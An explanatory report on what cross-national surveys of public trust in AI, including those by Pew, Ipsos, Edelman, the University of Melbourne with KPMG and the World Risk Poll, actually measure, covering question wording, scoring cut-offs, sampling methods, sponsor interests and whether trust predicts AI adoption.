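# What cross-national surveys of public trust in AI measure and predict

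## The main surveys and what they are used for

Universities, polling firms, consultancies and charities run cross-national surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask people in several countries the same questions and report the answers as national percentages. Some surveys cover whether people would rely on an AI system, and others cover whether AI excites or worries them. Companies and governments quote the results, often to predict that countries where more people trust AI will adopt it faster and regulate it more lightly.

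Surveys find more trust in AI in China and India than in most Western countries, but recorded use of AI does not follow that pattern. In October 2025 the public-relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people online in each of five countries how much they trusted AI. Its *Flash Poll* (2025) found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted it, compared with 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Edelman did not include India, but a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, from the previous winter, found high trust there too. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published yearly by Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that survey's results for employees. More than 80% in India and China said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, trust was between 40% and 48%.

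Microsoft instead uses data sent back by devices to estimate its AI user share, the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share at 42.2% in Britain and 31.3% in the United States. India's share was 15.7% in the second half of 2025, according to the news report *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* (2026). For China, THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives 15.4%, from an earlier Microsoft estimate that put the United States at 26.3%. The Chinese figure is the least reliable of these. Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Even so, actual use in China would have to be about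 1.7 times the estimate to match the American figure of 26.3%.

The gap in enthusiasm for AI between India and Western countries shrinks when interviewers survey Indians face to face. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 16% of Indians were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 13% of Britons and 10% of Americans. However, only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, compared with 39% of Britons and 50% of Americans. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Online surveys may find great enthusiasm in India largely because they reach only Indians who are online. Pew did not survey China, so its survey cannot be used to check the online results from there.

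### The recurring surveys

The last two series are the AI Monitor and the World Risk Poll. Ipsos, a market-research company, has run the AI Monitor every year since 2022. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 round, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous and 29% said they were excited. The average for nervousness across 32 countries was 50%. The polling company Gallup carries out the World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, as part of Gallup's own yearly world survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the questions from each round.

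| Survey | Sponsor | Waves asking about AI | Countries and people, latest wave | Mode | Headline question, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, attitudes and use of AI | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Late 2022; November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 countries, 48,340 people | Online | Would you rely on AI output and share information with an AI system? |
| AI Monitor | Ipsos | Yearly from 2022; latest March to April 2026 | 32 countries, 23,532 people | Mainly online | Do products and services using AI make you excited? Nervous? |
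| Global Attitudes Survey | Pew Research Center | Spring 2025 (June in the US) | 25 countries, 28,333 people outside the US and 5,023 in it | Phone, face to face and probability-based panels | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? |
| Flash poll | Edelman | November 2023 (the baseline for trends); October 2025 | 5 countries, about 5,000 people | Online | How much do you trust AI? |
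| World Risk Poll | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2019; 2021 | Over 120 countries, over 125,000 people | Interviewers, within the Gallup World Poll | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country? |

The surveys differ in ways the table does not show. In the Melbourne survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) gave every respondent a definition of AI and then randomly assigned each to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The attitude questions referred only to that subject, so a national figure that pools all four combines answers about, for example, healthcare and hiring. Only 17 of the 47 countries also took part in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so trends can be measured only in those 17. The survey is a repeated cross-section, in which each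 wave questions new people, so it cannot show that any one person changed their mind.

Ipsos runs the most frequent survey, but its list of countries has changed from year to year. The 2025 survey covered 30 countries and 23,216 people. Stanford HAI says that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for that year separately, and that these data may be missing from Ipsos' own published reports. Anyone comparing Ipsos averages from two sources should check whether both include China.

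Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, whether its growing use concerned or excited them, and whom they trusted to regulate it. Across the 25 countries, a median of 42% chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". This partly explains why Pew found no country where more than three in ten were mainly excited.

The World Risk Poll covers far more countries than the other surveys, including poor ones that market researchers mostly skip. In 2021 it asked whether AI would help or harm and whether people would feel safe in a driverless car. The published questionnaires for 2023 and 2025 contain no question on AI, so the broadest evidence on public views of AI predates ChatGPT. The 2025 questionnaire does ask people to name the greatest risk to their safety in their own words, but the nearest category for the answer "AI" is "Internet/technology related risks".

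### How the surveys find people

Three of the five surveys rely wholly or mainly on opt-in online panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take internet surveys, often for small rewards. The survey company draws people from the pool until it has filled quotas by age, sex and region, so that the sample resembles the country on those traits. In a probability sample, by contrast, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Pew recruits its American panel from home addresses picked at random. Elsewhere it telephoned people in 13 countries, interviewed them face to face in ten, and used a probability-based panel in Australia. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover, so an online sample can include the right number of women over 55 and still leave out all those who never go online. A poll's published margin of error doesn't include error from the choice of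 pool. Edelman's figure of 3.1 percentage points per country is what chance alone would produce in a random sample of 1,000. The problem is mild in Britain, where nearly everyone is online, and serious in a country like Nigeria, where Stanford HAI describes the Melbourne survey's respondents as disproportionately urban and educated.

### Trust, acceptance and use

People who quote these surveys often treat "trusts AI" as if it meant "will use AI", but trustworthiness, trust and use are different things. A navigation app's trustworthiness is how often its routes are correct and safe, whatever drivers believe, which engineers can test but pollsters cannot. A driver's trust can mean her willingness to rely on the app, as when she turns down an unfamiliar lane because the route goes that way, or her belief that the app is reliable and safe. The Melbourne questions about work are closer to measuring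 willingness to rely. Edelman asks how much people trust AI and leaves them to decide what that means.

Acceptance means approving of AI, or at least tolerating it, even when someone else is using it. For example, a patient accepts AI if she does not mind software reading her X-ray before the doctor does. Intention is a plan to use AI, such as a man's plan to try a chatbot on his tax return. Behaviour is what he actually does when he prepares the return.

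Edelman asked about most of these in a single questionnaire, and the answers differed widely. In China, 87% trusted AI, but only 54% said they embraced its growing use, which is a measure of acceptance. In the United States, 32% trusted AI, 17% embraced its growing use and 49% rejected it. Yet 37% of American employees said they used AI in their jobs at least weekly, about twice the share of Americans who embraced its growing use, although the question about use at work went only to employees. In Britain, 37% of employees also said they used AI at least weekly, while 46% of the public rejected its growing use. Employers may require the tool, or workers may find it useful and still dislike the direction AI is taking.

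Reported behaviour is also a survey answer, so defects in the sample affect it too. This is probably one reason the Melbourne survey and Microsoft rank countries so differently. The Melbourne survey asked employees online about their use of AI at work, while Microsoft estimates use across the whole working-age population, including farmers and people without a computer. Stanford HAI notes that employees in emerging economies reported the most use, even though use across whole populations rises with national income.

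### Who pays, and what they publish

KPMG advises organisations on AI governance, the rules and checks they use to control their AI systems. That business benefits from a finding that people want AI under better control. Gillespie and colleagues disclose that KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the research, and state that the university team conducted it independently.

Edelman sells advice on reputation and communication, and parts of its poll report read like a sales pitch. One section is titled "Trust Powers Artificial Intelligence Adoption", and the closing pages advise companies to win people over through peers and personal experience. Ipsos sells consumer research to companies. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* presents the 2025 wave as a guide to how brands might use AI and how that would affect public trust. Microsoft,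 which supplies the figures on use, sells AI products and benefits when adoption appears rapid.

Pew has less at stake because it is a subsidiary of a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and takes no policy positions. The Lloyd's Register Foundation aims to make the world safer, so it has some interest in risk as a subject, but it sells nothing that depends on whether people like AI. It does invite outsiders to propose topics and help pay for future rounds.

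There is no sign that any sponsor altered the percentages. A sponsor's interests are more likely to influence which questions are asked. For example, Stanford HAI reproduces a chart from Ipsos and Google in which people had to choose between "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and "protecting industries through regulation". A company that faces regulation has good reason to favor this question, which doesn't mention protecting people.

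Readers can catch such problems only where the question wording is public. Pew publishes its questionnaire, the answers from each country and a long description of its methods. The Foundation publishes the questions for every round, and researchers can link the answers to the much larger Gallup World Poll dataset. This makes its survey the best of the five for testing rival explanations, although the Foundation has stopped asking about AI. Edelman shortens its questions in the charts, prints the scale and scoring beneath them, and puts the full wording in a technical appendix. Microsoft releases its country estimates as a data file, with a paper on the method.

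### From percentage to forecast

Microsoft's own report uses a survey figure as a forecast. To explain the rapid growth of AI use in Asia, it cites positive sentiment in Thailand and Turkey, from an earlier edition of Stanford's index, as a sign of "sustained openness and demand" that helps adoption turn into widespread use. Thailand's AI user share did grow by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, but from a low base. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), in a September report on Microsoft's next wave, gives a share of 13.4% for Thailand and 18.8% for the world. Thai enthusiasm is therefore consistent with the growth of AI use but not with its level, and a forecaster who does not specify in advance which of the two is being predicted can hardly be proved wrong.

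Edelman treats trust as a driver of adoption. It calculates that people who trust AI are about 16% more likely to be enthusiastic adopters, and people who feel well informed about AI about 17% more likely. However, all the answers come from the same people in the same fortnight, and the outcome, enthusiasm, is another attitude. Trust may lead people to use AI, but the poll also contains evidence that a few good experiences may lead them to trust it. In the four countries where Edelman made the comparison, people whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas trusted it 36 to 45 points more than people for whom it had made no difference.

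A claim that an attitude predicts an outcome should therefore meet three conditions. Pollsters must have measured the attitude before the outcome happened. Places or people with more of the attitude must later show reliably more, or reliably less, of the outcome. And the attitude must add information beyond obvious alternative predictors, such as income.

Two countries in Pew's survey show why a single country can't establish whether attitudes toward AI predict its use. South Koreans were the least worried of all 25 publics in early 2025, and their AI user share then rose by 6.4 points between the second half of that year and the first quarter of 2026, the largest gain among the 25 leading economies in Microsoft's table. Israelis were the most excited public in Pew's survey, at 29%, but Israel had the smallest gain in the same table, 2.0 points. South Korea's gain also has another possible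 explanation, because Microsoft credits much of the country's earlier surge to a new ChatGPT model that handled Korean far better.

Income is the rival that matters most for use. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind AI user share, found a strong correlation between that share and gross domestic product across 147 economies. The third part of the test amounts to a comparison of two forecasts. The first uses only what is cheap to know:

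next year's use = a + b × income + c × this year's use

The second forecast adds one more term, d × this year's trust. If its errors are smaller than the first forecast's in countries that were not used to set a, b, c and d, then trust helps predict the outcome. If the errors stay the same, the survey adds no predictive information beyond national incomes and last year's figures.

Leaving income out can even reverse the apparent relationship between trust and use. Britons, Germans and Americans are richer than Brazilians and Chinese and trust AI less. If wealth also raises AI use, through faster connections and more office work, then trust will seem to go with low use across countries, even if it encourages use within every country. Within each country, people who trust AI are more likely to accept it. In Britain, 43% of those who trust AI embrace its growing use, compared with 2% of those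 who distrust it. But a pattern among people in one country is not a sound basis for forecasting a pattern among countries. Five countries are too few to separate the effects of trust and income. The Melbourne survey's 47 might be enough, although even there the two are likely to be so closely correlated that the estimate will be rough.

The alternatives to trust as a predictor are different for laws and organised resistance. Only 22% of Greeks trust their country to regulate AI effectively, but the same European Union AI law covers Greece and Germany regardless of public trust, so a forecast of AI laws has to include EU membership. For protests against data centres, the obvious alternative predictor is where companies are trying to build them.

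## How the questions are worded

A forecast based on American opinion of AI could start from any of several survey figures. In its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that products and services using AI made 64% of Americans nervous and 33% excited. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) found that only 10% were more excited than concerned. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the flash poll described above, found that 32% trusted AI. Someone could quote the 33% to show that Americans are keen on AI, or the 10% to show the opposite.

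These surveys were all conducted within a year, so changes in opinion probably explain little of the spread in their results. The samples also differ, but much of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked and how they turned the answers into a percentage.

| Survey | What people judged | Answers on offer | How the pollster scored them | US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2026 | Products and services using AI | Agreement with two separate statements | Share agreeing with each | 64% nervous, 33% excited |
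| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Increased use of AI in daily life | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Share choosing each | 50% concerned, 10% excited, 38% both |
| Edelman, 2025 | AI as a technology | Nine-point trust scale | Top four points count as trust | 32% trust |
| Edelman, 2025 | Growing use of AI | Resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic, passionate | Bottom two count as "reject", top two as "embrace" | 49% reject, 17% embrace |
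| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | One of four types of AI | Seven items on a seven-point scale | One combined score | 3.8 out of 7 |

### How each format produces its figure

Ipsos counts how many people agree with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and how many agree with the same statement with "excited" in place of "nervous". A person can agree with both statements or with neither, so the two totals don't show how many people have both feelings. Among Americans, 64% were nervous and 33% were excited, so the share with neither feeling could be anywhere from 3%, if nobody had both, to 36%, if everyone who was excited was also nervous. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which would raise both figures.

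Pew instead asks which of the two feelings is stronger. Its 10% is the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned, which is a much stricter test than agreeing that AI is exciting. Another 38% said they were equally concerned and excited. Together, 48% were at least as excited as concerned, so the Ipsos figure of 33% is compatible with Pew's. The middle answer is also a little ambiguous, because people who feel neither concern nor excitement have no option of their own and may pick "equally" as the closest.

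Question format can also change how far apart two countries appear. On the Ipsos question, 62% of Britons and 64% of Americans are nervous, a gap of 2 points. On Pew's question, 39% of Britons and 50% of Americans are more concerned than excited, a gap of 11 points. One likely reason is that more Britons than Americans chose Pew's middle answer (46% against 38%). The wording may also matter, because "nervous" describes a person's own unease, while "concerned" can include worry for other people.

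There is good evidence that excitement and worry are separate feelings, not two ends of one scale. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for Google and found that the four themes in the title, taken separately, distinguished the countries' responses. The Melbourne survey asked about each emotion on its own five-point scale. Worldwide, 61% felt at least moderately worried and 60% at least moderately excited, so at least 21% must have felt both. Pew's question is therefore useful for learning which feeling is stronger, and the Ipsos pair is better for learning how common each one is.

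Some questions offer no middle option. Edelman asked whether people like the respondent were more likely to be "left out and left behind" when it came to any real gains from generative AI or to "realize great gains and advantages". In the United States, 54% chose the first. But neither option fits a person who expects modest gains, which may well be the most common expectation. Edelman also asked whether business leaders would be honest or dishonest with employees about the jobs that generative AI would eliminate. The 70% of Americans who expected dishonesty had no way to say if they expected few job losses.

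### Where the pollster draws the line

A top-box score is the share of respondents who choose the highest points of a scale. On Edelman's nine-point trust scale, the top box is points 6 to 9. The 32% of Americans who trust AI are those who chose one of these points. The other 68% include everyone who chose the midpoint, so they do not all distrust it. Edelman also labels a country as trusting if at least 60% of its people trust AI, neutral from 50% to 59%, and distrusting below that. A country where 45% trusted AI, 40% chose the midpoint and 15% distrusted it would be labeled distrusting, the same as the United States.

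Where Edelman draws the line matters even more for its question about AI's growing use. It counts people who call themselves "hesitant" as rejecting AI, although many hesitant people go on to do what they hesitated over. It counts people who call themselves "comfortable" as neither rejecting nor embracing AI, and about a third of US respondents fall into this middle group. If Edelman counted comfort as acceptance, it could report that about 51% of Americans accept the growing use of AI, three times the 17% who embrace it.

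The looser count can also change the order of countries with similar results. Germany has the smallest share of people who embrace AI's growing use, at 16%, just below the United States and Britain. But only 42% of Germans reject it, compared with 46% of Britons and 49% of Americans, so Germany is the most accepting of the three by the looser count. China and Brazil are well ahead of the other countries and come first and second either way.

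Gillespie and colleagues also had to choose how to group the middle answers. When they asked people across 47 countries how far they accepted or approved of AI, 28% said not at all or slightly, 39% moderately, and 33% highly or completely. Their headline figure of 72% who accept its use includes everyone who answered "moderately". The question also combines acceptance and approval, so a worker who tolerates her employer's software without liking it has to decide which of the two to answer about. On trust, the headline figure of 54% who are wary combines the 35% who are unwilling to trust AI with the 19% who are neither willing nor unwilling. Grouping the 19% with those willing to trust AI would instead give 65% who are not unwilling to trust it.

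The Melbourne trust score depends less on any one phrase, because it combines seven items. Among other things, people rate how willing they are to rely on information from an AI system, to share information about themselves so that the system can do something for them, and to trust it. Each answer runs from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing), so the American average of 3.8 is slightly below neutral. The same Americans averaged 4.4, slightly above neutral, on a nine-item scale about whether AI applications are accurate, safe and so on. A journalist could therefore accurately report from the same survey either that Americans are a little unwilling to trust AI or that they find it fairly trustworthy.

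Averages hide disagreement. A country where everyone answers 4 has the same score as one where half answer 1 and half answer 7, although the second is far more likely to have an angry public argument about AI. A combined score can also hide differences between one person's answers. Someone might gladly rely on a chatbot's advice about a boiler but refuse to tell it anything about her health, and her score would be near the middle.

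A hypothetical respondent shows how the formats differ. She is an American who uses a chatbot to plan meals and worries that her brother will lose his job to AI. She agrees with both Ipsos statements, so she counts as nervous and as excited. Pew records her as equally concerned and excited. She gives AI 6 out of 9 for trust, which puts her in the 32% that Edelman counts as trusting AI, and says she is comfortable with its growing use, which keeps her out of the 17%. If she chose 5 instead of 6 after a bad week, she would no longer count as trusting AI, although her opinion would have hardly changed.

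### What "AI" means in each survey

Pollsters also describe AI to respondents in very different ways. Pew Research Center explains in its first AI question that AI learns "tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. Gillespie and colleagues adapt the OECD's definition of AI as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They add everyday examples, such as spotting credit card fraud and helping to diagnose disease. Edelman's question about the growing use of AI names machine learning, natural language processing and generative AI, which helps only people who already know those terms.

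The World Risk Poll's wording is the outlier. In 2021 its interviewers introduced AI as "machines or robots that can think" and make their own decisions, then asked the help-or-harm question about the next 20 years. Someone who hears this description may picture a walking robot, while a respondent to Pew's survey may picture voice-recognition software, so the two could answer differently even if they agree about AI.

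When a pollster doesn't define AI, people use their own idea of it, which often excludes much of what engineers would include. Before showing respondents their definition, Gillespie and colleagues asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Although 90% of people used social media, 47% were unaware that it relies on AI. For roughly half the public, a question about trust in AI that doesn't define the term probably isn't about the system that chooses their news feed.

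Some surveys may have good reason to define their terms only briefly or not at all. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports AIMS, a series of surveys on AI, morality and sentience. The researchers kept their definitions as simple as possible, partly to limit the influence of their own wording. They regard people's differing interpretations as part of the public opinion they want to measure. This argument is strongest when the aim is prediction. A voter in a local ballot on a data center acts on her own idea of AI, without first being given a formal definition such as the OECD's. A careful definition makes answers easier to compare, but it may also make them less like the opinions people act on.

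### Testing the wording by experiment

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by splitting one sample at random, giving each part a different version of the question and comparing the answers. When they compare two surveys instead, differences in sample, date and country can also affect the results. The Melbourne survey used the random method, assigning each person to one of four types of AI. Each person read a description of that type and then answered the same trust questions about it.

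| Type of AI | Unwilling to trust | Neither | Willing to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| AI in general | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Generative AI | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Hiring and promotion | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The share of people who trusted healthcare AI was 10 percentage points higher than the share who trusted AI for hiring, a gap of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Each group had about 12,000 people, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3 percentage points between random groups of that size. Within a single country, each group had only about 250 people, and chance can produce a gap of almost nine percentage points, so one country's ranking of the four types means little. But healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

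The survey's headline figure, that 46% of people are willing to trust AI, is the average of the four groups. It would have been about 44% without the healthcare group and 52% with only that group. A later survey that asked about a different mix of subjects could therefore show a rise or fall in trust even if trust had not changed. The subject still matters much less than the country. The share willing to trust AI was 79% in Nigeria and below 30% in Finland and Japan, a gap about five times as large as the one between subjects.

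The experiment can't show why healthcare does better. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and already trust medical professionals. The descriptions may have contributed too. The healthcare text described AI that was used to "improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors used to inform their decisions. The hiring text described AI that could predict which employees were most likely to quit and that managers used. Random assignment shows that the field and its description together made a difference, but separating their effects would have required two versions of each text, one favorable and one neutral.

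Other experiments change the wording but keep the subject the same. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier research in which people read about crime in a city. Those who read a description of crime as a virus were more likely to favor rehabilitation over punishment than those who read a description of it as a beast. If one metaphor can shift views on a subject as familiar as crime, the phrase "robots that can think" could plausibly shift views on AI, which many people know much less about.

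*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) applies this kind of test to AI directly. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of news features, white papers and technical background, and answered the questions again. The researchers assigned the packets at random. The packets differed in whether they used human-like language and in which of two types of AI system they described. For each type of system, the effect of the language is a difference between two changes:

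effect = (after − before, human-like packet) − (after − before, plain packet)

The subtraction removes changes caused by just reading about AI or by answering the same question twice. But a packet contains much more material than the single sentence in the World Risk Poll, so even an exact estimate from this design would not measure how far that sentence moves answers.

### Question order and "don't know"

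The preceding questions can also affect an answer. In 2019 the World Risk Poll asked about AI in a list with genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation questionnaires, interviewers asked about AI on its own, after questions about stolen personal data and whether people would feel safe in a driverless car. The 2021 version also added "on their own" to the description of thinking machines. If the share expecting harm changed between the two rounds, we can't tell how much of that reflects a change in opinion. AIMS addresses order effects by shuffling the items within each section, which spreads the influence of neighboring questions evenly across items but doesn't remove it.

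Pollsters also differ in how they treat people who have no opinion. The World Risk Poll has separate codes for "don't have an opinion", "neither" and "don't know". If people ask what the question means, interviewers tell them to answer as they understand it or to say they have no opinion. Pew's question about concern and excitement does not include a no-opinion option in its wording. Only 1% of Americans gave no answer to it, but 26% of people in India, 20% in both Nigeria and Turkey, and 16% in Israel gave none.

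These missing answers change the percentages. Pew keeps them in the total and reports that 29% of Israelis were more excited than concerned. Among Israelis who gave an answer, the share was about 35%. In India, counting only people who gave an answer raises the excited share from 16% to 22% and the concerned share from 19% to 26%. Gillespie and colleagues report "don't know" when at least 5% of people choose it, and otherwise drop those answers and recalculate the percentages. Comparing India across surveys therefore requires first putting the figures on the same basis.

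Offering "not sure" in the question itself probably leads more people to choose it. When Pew Research Center asked how much people trusted various powers to regulate AI, the question ended with "or are you not sure?". In Japan, 37% were not sure about the European Union and 21% about their own country, although only 1% didn't answer the question on concern and excitement. The subject also matters. In India, only 3% were not sure about their own country as a regulator, far fewer than the quarter who couldn't say how AI made them feel. Pew didn't randomize the offer, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

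### Trust in the technology, the company and the regulator

A person can trust a chatbot's answers but distrust the company that sells it and the government that is supposed to supervise both. Reports on "trust in AI" often merge these opinions. For example, the polling firm Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) openly measures AI trust mainly through trust in AI brands. Respondents say whether they trust each brand to "do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all. The question is about a company's conduct, so someone could answer "not at all" because of how a firm treats its workers and still rely on its product every day. An average across brands can also change when Morning Consult adds a brand to its list, even if nobody has changed their mind.

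Edelman's results vary widely with what people are asked to trust. In its 2024 survey, trust in the technology sector was 26 points higher than trust in AI. Comfort with AI also varied with who was using it. In the 2025 poll, 46% of American employees were comfortable with their own employer's use of AI, while Americans' comfort with its use by business in general, the media and government ranged from 17% to 30%.

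Combining different objects of trust can also distort explanations of why people don't use AI. Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they didn't use it more, and grouped three of the answers as "trust issues". Two were worries about personal data, one of them specifically about what AI companies would do with it. The third was "I do not trust AI technology". In China 43% of these infrequent users had trust issues, but only 5% said they didn't trust the technology. In the United States the figures were 70% and 43%. A company that read only the combined figure might try to reassure Chinese customers about accuracy, when nearly all of their worry is about data. The grouping also helps produce the headline that trust is a bigger obstacle than motivation or access, although in Britain more infrequent users cited lack of interest, need or opportunity (60%) than trust (55%).

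Trust in regulators is another separate opinion. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 16% were more excited than concerned about AI. Among Americans the figures were 44% and 10%. A single trust score that averaged such answers could stay flat while confidence in the technology rose and confidence in the government fell, and those two changes would matter for different forecasts. Ipsos avoids some of this confusion by using separate statements about AI and about whether companies that use it will protect personal data.

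### Letting people answer in their own words

Closed questions limit people to the answers the pollster thought of. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and explain why. They collected about 1,000 responses in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Software sorted most of the 11,790 valid answers into 50 groups by meaning, and the researchers merged these into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

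They also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it":

human-likeness = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". A comparison to a library would probably score below zero. The metaphors and the scores drawn from them accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust, which the researchers measured with three ordinary closed items. The two methods therefore overlap, but the metaphors leave most of the differences in people's trust ratings unexplained.

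The open question adds reasons. Someone who calls AI a thief is making a complaint that a rating of 2 out of 7 doesn't record. But the results still depend on the researchers' choices, since they decided which groups to merge and how similar a stray answer had to be to join one. The method is also hard to repeat across 30 languages, because metaphors and even pronouns work differently in them. It is excellent for finding out what to put in a closed questionnaire, but probably too laborious to replace one.

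### The case for asking the same simple question every year

Given all these problems, it may seem odd that so many surveys keep using one short, crude question. The best defense is that a constant error does no harm to a trend. Suppose that the wording of the Ipsos statement makes 10 points too many people say they are nervous. If it does so every year, the error disappears when one year's figure is subtracted from another's:

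measured change = true change + (this year's error − last year's error)

Ipsos used the same statements from 2022 to 2025, so Stanford HAI can compare answers across four years. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and a change in wording can't explain that rise. The World Risk Poll lost this consistency when it rewrote its question after one round. Short questions are also easier to translate, and readers can judge what a single printed sentence measures more easily than what a seven-item score measures.

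However, the errors cancel only if people keep understanding the question in the same way. The AIMS questions were designed to last, for example by leaving out particular systems, such as GPT-3, that people might later forget. But the meaning of "AI" has changed. Someone asked about products using AI in early 2022 might have thought of a voice assistant, while in 2026 they are more likely to think of a chatbot or software that makes purchases for them. A change in answers may therefore reflect a change in the technology as well as in people's attitude to it. Gillespie and colleagues had a similar problem when they added generative AI to their survey in 2024. To compare the results with 2022, they had to leave out the new group, which kept the comparison fair but removed the type of AI that had changed most.

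A pollster can update a question without breaking the series by giving the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half for one wave. The gap between the halves shows how much of any later jump comes from the new wording. This requires no extra interviews, although each half gives a less precise figure than the full sample would. A few fixed questions, with a randomized test whenever one has to change, would serve forecasters better than a frozen questionnaire or one rewritten every year.

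## Who answers and who is left out

Asking the same question every year does not make the results comparable if the survey reaches different people. In 2025, 65% of the Indians whom Ipsos surveyed said products and services using AI made them excited. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* puts the figure at 79% a year later. The 2025 sample was about 2,200 people from the top three social classes in cities and towns, about 1,800 of whom Ipsos interviewed face to face, according to Agency Reporter's *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians*, a trade-press copy of that year's release. The 2026 sample was 1,000 people interviewed online, all from the highest grade in a system that ranks Indian households by education and possessions (Ipsos, 2026). Some of the 14-point rise may be a real change in opinion, but a richer, entirely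 online sample would probably have given a higher figure in 2025 too.

A survey has coverage error when it cannot sample part of the population, such as people without internet access. Nonresponse occurs when the pollster tries to reach someone who is out, refuses or ignores the invitation. Which problem is larger depends on how the pollster finds people.

### How pollsters reach people

An opt-in panel can't reach a farmer in rural India who owns a basic mobile phone but has never been online, because companies recruit panel members through online advertisements, websites and rewards programs. The Melbourne team used panels from the supplier Dynata. Ipsos blends several panels with other sources, such as social media and rewards sites, to limit the bias from any one of them, according to Ipsos' *Our Brave New World*.

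Opt-in surveys lose people at every step. People who are offline never see the advertisement for the survey panel, and most people who are online never join. Many panel members ignore any given survey, and some try to respond after the quota for their age group is full. Nobody has a list of everyone who could have joined, so pollsters can't calculate what share of them answered.

An interviewer who visits in person might reach the farmer. Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 of the 140 countries and territories in its latest World Risk Poll, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Gallup first draws 100 to 125 small areas at random, usually giving populous areas a higher chance, and plans eight or ten interviews in each. The interviewer goes to a fixed starting point, turns right and tries every third household, making up to three attempts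 at each. She then lists everyone aged 15 or over in the household, and a computer picks one of them at random.

Gallup also skips places that are dangerous or very hard to reach, which removed about 30% of the population in Ethiopia, 29% in Somalia and 23% in both Chad and Mali, but less than 10% in India. It excludes people in barracks and dormitories too. When someone refuses or stays unavailable, the interviewer moves on to another household, so the sample probably has too many people who are often at home. Still, most people Gallup approaches in poor countries take part, with median response rates of 73% in Southern Africa and 65% in Southern Asia.

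A telephone survey could also reach the farmer, if the pollster dialed her number and she answered. Gallup dials random numbers or draws them from a national list, and makes at least five attempts at different times of day. For a landline, it may ask for whoever has the next birthday, so that people who usually answer the phone aren't overrepresented. People without a phone cannot take part, and neither can people who speak none of the survey's languages. The language restriction matters in the Gulf states, where many residents are migrants.

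The larger loss comes from people who don't answer or refuse. In Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup conducts all its interviews by phone, the median response rate was 3%. It was 4% in Eastern Asia, excluding China, and 12% in Northern America. A random selection of phone numbers therefore yields a sample largely of people willing to talk to pollsters.

Some surveys combine the methods. Pew surveys its randomly recruited American panel mostly online. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members sampled in February 2026 took part. That 87% response rate doesn't account for people who declined to join the panel or later quit. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed people mainly by phone for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), in some cases dialing at random and then filling quotas by age, gender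 and education. Phone surveys can reach people who have a phone but no internet, but the quotas don't show whether those who answered think like those who hung up.

### What the pollsters disclose

In 2025 Ipsos described its samples in 17 countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, as representative of adults under 75. It said its samples in 12 others, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. For the 2026 survey, Ipsos gives that warning for 15 countries, including China and India, and advises readers to treat the results there as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.

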